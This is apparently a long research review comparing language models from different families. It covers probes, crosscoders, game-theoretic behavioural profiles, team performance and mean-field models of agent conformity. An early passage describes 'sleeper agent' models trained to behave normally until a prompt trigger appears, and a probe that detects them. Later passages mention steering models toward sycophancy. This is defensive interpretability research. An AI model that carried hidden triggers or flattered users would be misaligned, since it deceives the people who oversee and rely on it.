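Probes can succeed on two models that organise the information differently. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) decoded emotions from models in the Llama and Gemma families. In the instruction-trained Llama 8B, the average similarity between activations was 0.89 for passages about the same emotion, even when the wording differed, and 0.78 for passages about different emotions. In Gemma 9B, both averages were about 0.96. This is weak evidence, since there were only four passages per domain, but it shows why probe accuracy and RSA can lead to different conclusions.

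Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that low probe accuracy does not prove that a model lacks the information, because the probe may be too simple or read the wrong layer. Because of the belief-action gap, a model may also play worse than another even if a probe can read an opponent's strategy from it more accurately.

A probe can sometimes predict a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear probe ranked triggered prompts above normal ones more than 99% of the time, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had trained it into the models themselves. An unknown difference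 in how two models treat their partners would be much harder to find this way.

### Building one dictionary for two models

*Crosscoders* can search for differences that nobody has specified in advance. A crosscoder is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of *features*, which are directions in the activations that ideally each correspond to one recognisable concept. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For a text $x$, feature $i$ has one strength $f_i(x)$ for both models but a separate direction $d_i^m$ in each model $m$. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations by adding up the active features:

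$$\hat{x}^m = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m + b^m,$$

where $b^m$ is a constant. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training objective, which the crosscoder minimises on average over many texts:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_{m} \lVert d_i^m \rVert.$$

The training loss penalises poor reconstructions and keeps most features inactive on any one text. After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions, one in each model. Similar lengths suggest that the models share the feature, while a length near zero in one model suggests that the feature exists only in the other.

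Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of a million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. In each model, they found between four and five thousand features that did not appear in the other, but they could not readily interpret most of them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because dictionary space is limited and a shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models. A feature that serves only one model therefore has to cover more to be worth including, and may respond to several unrelated things.

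The objective can also make a shared feature look exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways this happens. In *complete shrinkage*, a feature is weaker in one model, and the penalty removes it there altogether. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes an amount $a$ to a model's activations. The crosscoder then chooses a length $d$ that minimises

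$$(a - d)^2 + \lambda d,$$

so $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. If $\lambda = 1$, a contribution of 2 in the chat model gets a length of 1.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model gets zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model although both models have it.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder learns a shared concept separately for each model, for example as one feature only in the chat model and another only in the base model. The penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so the objective doesn't favour the correct description.

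Minder and colleagues tested for both problems in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were not exclusive to it. A different method, BatchTopK, largely removed both problems by keeping only the strongest features active instead of penalising their lengths.

They also tested whether the remaining differences affect the model's output. They added features from the BatchTopK crosscoder to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Some of these features therefore help produce the chat model's behaviour. Over whole responses, the full dictionary closed only 59% of the gap, so an operator who looked only at the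 dictionary would miss much of what changed.

### Crosscoders for models of different architecture

A company that mixes agents from different developers needs to compare models that don't share a base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended the method to such pairs. It reserved part of the dictionary for each model, which removes the pressure to represent one model's exclusive features as shared. On artificial data where the exclusive concepts were known, this recovered more of them but usually produced more false positives.

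Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with each feature strongly changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model. They also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference they had not known about.

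Many other features had no clear link to behaviour. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder with three different random starting points, the Party feature appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice. They recommend using the method to find candidates and then checking each one by steering. Even when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the concept. For example, Llama may encode the Party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

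*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also compared different architectures: an ordinary model and a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The results were less clear because the features did not separate cleanly into those shared by both models and those exclusive to one. Any count of the differences therefore depended on the cutoff the researchers chose.

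### Social features across model families

No published study appears to use RSA, CKA or crosscoders to compare how different model families represent other people's beliefs or intentions. Jeong's study is close, but it covers emotions in passages about people and does not involve tracking what anyone knows or plans. The similar patterns of attention heads in Qwen and Gemma do concern beliefs, but they show only that the two models combine their heads' effects in a similar way, which does not establish that they represent beliefs similarly.

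In the nearest result on social conduct, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama *sycophantic*, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. They found the shared features that most resembled it, then combined the matching directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with this combination made it sycophantic in much the same way. This suggests that researchers could sometimes find a social tendency in one model and test for it in another. It does not show whether the two models are equally sycophantic without steering, which an operator would need to know.

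### Who can look inside

All these methods need activations, which outsiders can get only from open-weight models, but many agents in use run on closed models. Anthropic could compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model because it owned both. Training a crosscoder on closed models from two companies would require activations from both models on the same texts, so at least one company would have to share its activations. Until that happens, nobody can check whether the two companies' agents represent each other in compatible ways.

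Outsiders can still compare what closed models write. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the responses of 32 models from six families to 10,000 prompts. Models from the same family formed clusters, and the distances between families shrank over time. Barez and colleagues also describe a method by Kempf and colleagues in which a language model reads many pairs of responses and proposes differences between the two models that wrote them. On many dimensions, this method matched one based on internal features, and it found more abstract differences in behaviour.

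## Comparing models by how they act in social dilemmas

Researchers comparing models, including closed ones, usually summarise how each model acts as a *behavioural profile*, a list of numbers measured across many controlled situations. Some call it a fingerprint.

The shortest profile of a model is a single number, such as how often it cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but this number depends heavily on the opponent. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates every time with an opponent that always cooperates, but only once with one that always defects, although it follows the same rule in both games. A better profile separately records how often the player cooperates after the opponent cooperates and after the opponent defects. For tit-for-tat, these rates are 100% and 0% against any opponent.

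*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how often 25 models cooperated after their opponent had cooperated and after it had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after cooperation and 4.5% after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated whatever its opponent did (2.1% and 1.0%). Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so an opponent could gain by defecting against it. These conditional rates are more useful than the overall cooperation rate for predicting how a group will behave, because agents in a group respond to each other's moves.

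### What makes two profiles comparable

Two profiles are comparable only if the models faced the same situations. Affonso's overall cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two models had different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only against fixed programs, while GPT-5 Nano and 15 mostly cheaper models also played against one another. Most of this gap cannot be due to the difference in opponents, because GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated even with opponents that had just cooperated.

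Experiments also have to vary arbitrary features of the prompt. Affonso randomized the letters and order of the two options in each trial. If the letters were fixed, a preference for the letter A, like the one Sobotka and colleagues found, could be mistaken for a preference for cooperation.

Equally trivial-looking changes can have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and changed only the format of the players' persona in the prompt. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with a plain format and 23.0% with a descriptive one. The largest gap between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. Two of these gaps are wider than the range Affonso found across 25 models, so a ranking based on one wording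 may not hold under another. The language of the prompt can also matter. In a public goods game described in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation tended to start higher in English than in Vietnamese, where it often fell more steeply in the early rounds.

Testing a model against fixed opponents can hide much of its sensitivity to wording. Changing the wording from plain to descriptive shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs, but by 75 points when two copies played each other. This is probably because, when a wording makes both copies a little more likely to defect, each also retaliates against the other's extra defections. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

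Finally, profiling a model requires repeated sampling, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The ten moves in a ten-round game are not independent observations, because one early defection can set off a long run of retaliation. The frontier models in Affonso's study played each game only once against each opponent, so their individual scores are imprecise.

### Strategic styles in tournaments

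A profile is most useful if it stays the same when conditions change. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most of them, the players were two language models and ten classic programs such as tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them.

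The researchers varied the probability that a match would end after each round and told the models what it was. At 10%, a match lasts about ten rounds on average, and a player facing tit-for-tat can expect to earn 30 points by always cooperating but only 14 by always defecting. At 75%, the average falls to 1.3 rounds and always defecting earns more, about 5.3 points compared with 4 for always cooperating.

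The table gives the share of moves in which two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. In the longest matches, GPT-4o mini finished with three players to Gemini's two. In one written explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end but cooperated anyway to build trust, so it had not simply overlooked the short horizon.

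The models also differed in how they reacted to exploitation. One tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the classic programs. After rounds in which they cooperated and their opponent defected, Claude cooperated again 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that each model has a distinctive and persistent style.

Gemini forgave less than GPT-4o mini in every tournament between these two versions, so the ordering persisted, but the rates themselves changed. GPT-4o mini forgave exploitation 15.5% of the time against the classic programs, a third of its rate in the tournament with Claude, although the chance of ending was 10% in both. The prompt contained up to 20 earlier moves, so GPT-4o mini may have been responding to more than the last round. Gemini cooperated after mutual cooperation 99% of the time in the long matches but never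 in the shortest ones, so a profile from the long matches would have been useless for predicting its play in the shortest. The evidence on which model wins is weaker still, because each main tournament ran only once, with small models that are now old.

### Turning a strategy into 5,461 numbers

Prompting a model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by having each model write down a whole strategy in advance. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and three games in which every player either cooperates or defects:

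- In the *public goods game*, each player keeps a point or contributes it. Contributions double, and all players share the result equally.
- In the *collective risk dilemma*, everyone receives two points if at least half the players contribute. Those who do not contribute keep one extra point.
- In the *common-pool resource game*, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, either with restraint or intensively. The stock regrows, but if everyone harvests a full stock intensively, it is gone for good.

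The researchers explained the game to each model and asked it to describe a strategy in words. They specified either a Collective attitude, by asking for an "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial" strategy, or a Selfish attitude, with words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". The same model then translated its description into a short program that reads the history of the game and returns a move. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

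One typical Collective program written by Claude contributes in the first round of the public goods game, and again whenever at least half of the other players contributed in the previous round. Otherwise, it contributes with a probability that falls from 0.7 to 0.25. A typical Selfish program written by GPT starts by defecting, and defects permanently once fewer than half of the others have contributed in two consecutive rounds.

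To compare the programs, Willis and colleagues ran each one on every possible history of a seven-round game with four players. The players are anonymous, so all a program sees from a past round is whether 0, 1, 2 or 3 opponents cooperated. There is one possible history before the first round, four before the second, 16 before the third and so on, which gives

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 + 4{,}096 = 5{,}461$$

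histories. Some programs make random choices, so the researchers ran each history 30 times and recorded how often the program cooperated. Each program thus becomes a point with 5,461 coordinates, and the distance between two points measures how differently two programs behave. To see how far a model's two attitudes lie apart, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_S \rVert}{s},$$

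where $\bar{x}_C$ and $\bar{x}_S$ are the average Collective and Selfish programs and $s$ is the typical distance of a program from the average of its own set. The table gives the cooperation rates of Collective and Selfish programs, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% and 8% (2.0) | 79% and 19% (1.7) | 51% and 28% (0.7) |
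| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% and 14% (0.9) | 70% and 22% (1.3) | 33% and 12% (0.6) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% and 9% (1.8) | 91% and 24% (2.0) | 67% and 15% (1.4) |

The attitude affected Gemini's programs least, and its Collective programs were less cooperative than the other models' in every game. The exact word also mattered in the common-pool game, where all three models wrote programs for "collective" that were closer to the Selfish set than to the programs for the other three Collective words.

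A serious weakness of these averages is that 4,096 of the 5,461 numbers, or 75%, concern the last round, when Selfish programs almost always defect because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish programs cooperated far more than the others in the first six rounds, yet their overall rate of 14% looks similar to Claude's 8% and GPT's 9%. The first round contributes only one number, although it influences everything that follows. Giving each round equal weight would make the profile more informative.

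### From four agents to 256

Gemini's early cooperation had a large effect once the programs played one another. Willis and colleagues formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs written by the same model, in every mixture of Collective and Selfish, and had them play 20 rounds. They scored each group's total points from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every program was Selfish. The researchers attribute this to its programs being more likely to cooperate in the first round. Claude's and GPT's scores dropped sharply when the share of Collective programs fell to about 40%, and GPT's groups came close to the worst possible result when most programs were Selfish.

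In the collective risk dilemma, a group earns the most when exactly half of its members contribute, because further contributions are wasted. Claude's groups needed about 40% Collective programs to do well, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. Groups with many more Collective programs than this contributed too much.

In the common-pool game, the best model depended on the size of the group. Groups of four Gemini programs did well with any mixture of attitudes, but in groups of 64, even all-Collective ones reached only 50%. All-Collective groups of Claude or GPT programs did well at every size. An operator who tested four agents and then deployed 64 could easily have picked the wrong model. The fingerprint would not have helped, because it also describes four-player games.

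### When users copy successful setups

People who use AI agents can switch to whatever seems to work for others. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, the users' programs play at least four games in random groups of 4 or 64. Every user $i$ then compares results with a random other user $j$ and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

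$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi$ is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly payoffs influence the decision. With $\beta = 1$, the value in the main experiment, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one whose payoff is 0.2 higher 55% of the time. The pull towards success is weak in any one generation but adds up over the 2,000 generations of a run. A user who switches receives a new program at random from the matching set, because users can tell each other which setup they use but rarely know the exact strategy. Occasional random changes keep every setup in play.

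The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective setup | Group score | Most common setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Selfish Gemini, 27% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | Selfish GPT, 65% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | Selfish GPT, 38% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | Selfish GPT, 80% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Collective Gemini, 43% |
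| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Selfish Claude, 38% |

Large groups did much worse in all three games. In the public goods game, this is partly because a player who contributes a point gets back half a point in a group of four, but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective users by chance, and that the high payoffs in these groups attract imitators. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be all Collective, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

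The difference between small and large groups persisted at other values of $\beta$. In the public goods game, groups of 64 scored 19% with weaker selection ($\beta = 0.25$) and 1% with stronger selection ($\beta = 4$), while groups of four scored 71% and 49%. In the common-pool game with groups of four, the share of Collective users fell to 12% under strong selection, yet the score rose to 94%. This happened because 87% of users had adopted Selfish Gemini, whose programs manage the resource well in small groups. The instruction users give their agents can therefore be a poor predictor of the outcome.

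Willis and colleagues present these results as a sign of where competition pushes a population, not as a forecast of how real users will behave. Users may stay loyal to a brand, face switching costs, or care about more than payoffs.

### What a written strategy leaves out

If an operator deploys the program itself, these tests cover the exact code that will run, and a person can read it beforehand. The tests are less informative about an agent that is prompted anew for each move, because it may not follow the plan it would have written. Llama, for example, often failed to choose the best move given its own stated belief about an opponent. Willis and colleagues did not check whether their three models play as their programs do.

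The programs also cannot exchange messages, recognise individual players or revise their plan when something unexpected happens. An agent that reads text at every step can do all of this, but each step also exposes it to the wording effects that Ye and colleagues measured.

### Do games predict teamwork?

The tests so far all compare models within games. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) asked whether a model's profile from games predicts how well copies of it work together on a realistic job. They tested 41 open-weight models from twelve families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

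Each model played six games in two groups of five, with 50 repetitions, and its average behaviour in each game gave a profile of six numbers. Three of the games resemble those of Willis and colleagues. A fourth is the common-pool game with an added stage in which players can pay to punish members of their own group. In the *weakest-link* game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort by any player. In *O-Ring*, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad contribution can ruin the whole team's output.

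For the realistic job, copies of the same model analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. They worked in four teams of two or three agents, one each for data, modelling, evaluation and writing, and paid for every step from a shared budget of between $0.50 and $10. The researchers had created the datasets, so they knew the right findings. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. There were 17,388 runs across 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

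A more capable model might both play better and write better reports. Kumar and colleagues therefore controlled for model size, whether the model reasons before it answers, and scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. The table shows how much each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in a game measure.

| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
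|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | no clear effect |
| Common pool with punishment: amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| O-Ring: amount taken | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods: given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

The O-Ring result is the most consistent, and its effect on quality is about twice as large as that of instruction following (+0.084). The result held when the researchers estimated the profiles from the games alone, although the effects on quality and completeness shrank slightly, to −0.129 and −0.214.

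Its meaning is less obvious. Kumar and colleagues sometimes describe a high O-Ring score as withdrawal from joint work, but what a player withdraws in this game is resources from a shared pool, in order to do the work. If all ten players take $w$ units each from the pool of 200, each team produces

$$1000 \times \left(1 - \frac{10w}{200}\right) \times \left(\frac{w}{10}\right)^5$$

and needs at least 50 for the players to be paid. Taking 5 units each yields 23, which is too little. Taking 6 yields 54, which is enough, and anything beyond that costs the players more without raising their reward. A very high score is therefore a sign of overuse, not of disengagement. That fits the science task, where agents that spend too freely can exhaust the budget before the report is finished.

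The other results do not support the idea that cooperative models make better teams. Models that gave more to their own group in the public goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game produced more accurate but less complete ones. Scores on the two common-pool games had very large but opposite effects on quality, and Kumar and colleagues think the contrast reflects how models respond to the threat of punishment. But the games are nearly identical, so most models probably score similarly on both. In that case the two effects largely cancel out, and a model one standard deviation higher on both measures would gain only 0.13 in quality.

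The estimates are probably also less certain than they look. The regression uses 3,473 results but only 41 models, and it describes each model by eleven numbers, six from the games and five for general ability. It has no term for other differences between models, such as how well they use the software tools, so the effect of one of these could easily be mistaken for an effect of how the models behave in the games.

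The games' practical advantage is that they take less time and fewer tokens than the science task. A profile becomes fairly stable after about 20 repetitions, and playing all six games once takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. Kumar and colleagues put the median saving at 67 times less time and 38 times fewer tokens. An operator who needs only a few science runs would save much less, since 20 repetitions of the games take about as long as three science runs.

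### Forecasting a new model

A correlation across 41 models does not show that the relationship can predict a new model's team performance. To test that, researchers would have to fit the relationship on some model families and predict the team performance of a family they had left out, and Kumar and colleagues report no such test.

Extrapolating from a developer's earlier models is risky too. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Over three generations of Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then to 56.8%. Payne and Alloui-Cros had found OpenAI's models more cooperative than Google's. The same is true of the older models in Affonso's data, but among the newer ones, Google's are more cooperative. Anthropic's four frontier models all had cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%, so extrapolating from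 one to the next would have worked.

A model's behavior in abstract games may not carry over to realistic situations. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of simple games, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the scenarios built on the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 49% of the time, compared with 1.5% in Affonso's abstract games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 9% of the time, compared with 56.2% in Affonso's games.

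The number of rounds may explain the difference for Gemini. Each of these scenarios involves a single decision, whereas most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when no later rounds remained for its choice to affect. The same is true of a single decision, so a detailed profile could have predicted Gemini's low score, though its average could not. The number of rounds doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's 49%, because that model almost never cooperated in any round of the abstract games. Sampling noise doesn't explain it either, since the score varied by only about three points between repeated runs. The realistic setting probably changed how the model acted.

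## From one agent's responses to the outcome of a fully connected group

Researchers can sometimes calculate what a whole group will do from measurements of how one agent responds to others. The calculation starts from a *response function*, the probability that an agent takes an action given what it sees others doing. Baumann and Starnini measured one by recording how often a model reshared a post at each level of support.

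The calculation is simplest when every agent can see or meet every other, because they all then face much the same situation. A *mean-field prediction* replaces the individual interactions with their average and calculates where that average will settle.

### Agents that see everyone's opinion

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, had groups of agents choose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. At the start, half the agents supported each letter. The researchers then picked one agent at random and gave the model a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the letter each one supported. They described the others as "all your friends" and asked which opinion the agent wanted to support, without offering a reward or asking for agreement. The reply became the agent's new opinion, and they picked another agent.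 The agents had no memory, and the list left out the agent's own current opinion, so a choice could depend only on what the others supported.

If $N_+$ of the $N$ agents support the first option and $N_-$ the second, the average opinion is

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and a group of 50 that splits 30 to 20 has $m = 0.2$. The researchers measured how often ten models chose the first option at different values of $m$. For nine of them, the probability approximately followed the same S-shaped curve:

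$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and at very high values it always sides with the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and tended to go slightly against small majorities.

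Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of magnets, where each atom tends to align with the average of all the others. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore use existing results from physics.

### Where the group settles

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option. With a majority force of 1.5, the next agent has a 65% chance of choosing that option. This is higher than the 60% who support it, so the majority tends to grow. With a majority force of 0.8, the chance is 58%, so the majority tends to shrink.

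The general rule follows from counting gains and losses. The first option gains a supporter when the simulation picks one of its opponents, who make up $(1-m)/2$ of the group, and that agent switches, which happens with probability $P(m)$. It loses one when the simulation picks a supporter, with probability $(1+m)/2$, and that agent switches the other way. If one unit of time gives each agent one update on average, the expected change is

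$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2P(m) - 1 - m = \tanh(\beta m) - m.$$

The average stops moving when

$$m^* = \tanh(\beta m^*).$$

An even split, $m^* = 0$, always satisfies this equation. But for small $m$, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$, so a small majority grows if $\beta$ is above 1 and shrinks if $\beta$ is below 1. When $\beta$ is above 1, the equation has two more solutions, one for each option, and the group moves towards one of them. The table gives some values for a group of 50.

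| Majority force $\beta$ | Size of the long-run average opinion $m^*$ | Average number of agents in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

A majority force of 1.5 is thus enough for a large majority but usually not for unanimity, because three or four agents typically disagree at any moment. They would all have to come round at about the same time. When $\beta$ is fairly large, the minority makes up a fraction of about $e^{-2\beta}$ of the group, or $Ne^{-2\beta}$ agents. This number falls to one when

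$$\beta_t = \frac{\ln N}{2},$$

which is about 1.96 for 50 agents. De Marzo and colleagues derived the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations in $m$. Above the threshold, the time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group will practically never get there.

In simulations with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did within ten updates per agent. GPT-4 Turbo's average time to unanimity matched the theory for groups of up to 1,000, although the researchers could afford only one run at that size.

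These results confirm that the mathematics works, but they are a fairly easy test because the researchers measured the curve with the same prompt that the groups used, and agents without memory had nothing else to respond to. The forecast also covers only whether the group will agree, not which letter it will choose. The researchers randomly swapped the two labels to cancel out any preference for a letter, so both options were equally likely to win.

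### The critical group size

For most of the models, the majority force eventually weakened as the list of agents grew, while the threshold for unanimity rose. The *critical group size* is the size at which the two are equal. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

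The researchers also gave 150 Llama agents a series of such choices and split the group whenever it failed to agree. The group split repeatedly until the subgroups were small enough to keep agreeing. One subgroup of 25 agreed quickly.

These limits are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. Although *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports the same four limits from the published version.

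Researchers disagree about why the majority force weakened. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which repeated the measurement on six models with the original prompt, attributes the decline to perception, since a model has more trouble counting the opinions in a longer list. De Marzo and colleagues had argued against this explanation using a control task, in which they asked models for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced sequence. Models were about as accurate with 501 letters as with 51. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right at least 80% of the time, although it could not follow the majority even in small groups. But a plain sequence of letters may be easier to read than a list of names and opinions, so the control doesn't rule out a perception problem.

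The two studies also define the critical size differently. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* defines it as the size at which the majority force falls to 1, so there is no critical size unless the force declines as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues use a threshold that rises with group size, so even a constant majority force has a critical size, $N = e^{2\beta}$, which is about 400 agents for $\beta = 3$. A group above that size could still reach a very large majority, so the right definition depends on whether an operator needs every agent to agree.

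In some models, the majority force stays about the same or rises slightly as the group grows. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found this in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. The threshold for unanimity rises from 1.5 to 3.1 over that range, so these models could still have a critical size.

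*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that "a single measured number is enough" to predict how a group of agents running the same model will behave. This holds only if the group size and the prompt stay the same. In the original study, the curve fit Llama 3 70B's responses poorly for two of the five prompt wordings.

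### When the agents prefer one option

Most real choices are not between meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues therefore tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from renewable energy or fossil fuels to cats or dogs. They added a bias $h$ to the curve:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}.$$

A positive $h$ means the agent prefers the first option. An agent with $h = 0.2$ chooses each option half the time when $m = -0.2$, so a 60–40 lead for the second option cancels out the preference.

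The group now settles where $m = \tanh[\beta(m + h)]$, and where it ends up can depend on where it started. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. If fewer than about 71% of the agents start with the option they would normally reject, the group moves to 99% support for the preferred one. If more than 71% do, the group stays on the rejected option, with about 94% support. This can happen only if $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

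$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 2$, the group should return to the preferred option from any starting point if the bias is stronger than about 0.27.

The researchers tested this boundary with 20 random opinion pairs per model. They started each group with 95% of its agents on the side the model did not favour, and ran it ten times. The boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from the pairs whose groups returned to the favoured side. Groups of Gemma 3 27B, for example, always returned to renewable energy, however many agents started out supporting fossil fuels. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, groups that began evenly split chose self-identification, but almost every group that began with 90% support for biological sex kept that position.

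This forecast is more useful than the one for meaningless letters because it predicts which option will win, but it is sensitive to the prompt. Five different introductions to the list all produced the same type of curve, but $\beta$ and $h$ changed enough that an opinion pair near the boundary could cross it.

The two numbers can also be used to compare models. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemma 3 27B groups can get stuck on the option they would normally reject, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Larger models usually had a stronger majority force than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. Most models tended to favour the same side of an issue, especially if they came from the same family.

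*Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a related statistical model to communities of agents and finds that social pressure favours consensus in all four language models tested. But researchers need to measure an agent's response to a group directly, because they can't just add up its responses to individual agents, as *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) explains. If the influences added up, an agent that moves towards one peer would move at least as far towards a group. An additive rule therefore can't describe an agent that yields to one peer but hardly responds to several.

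### Agents that meet in pairs

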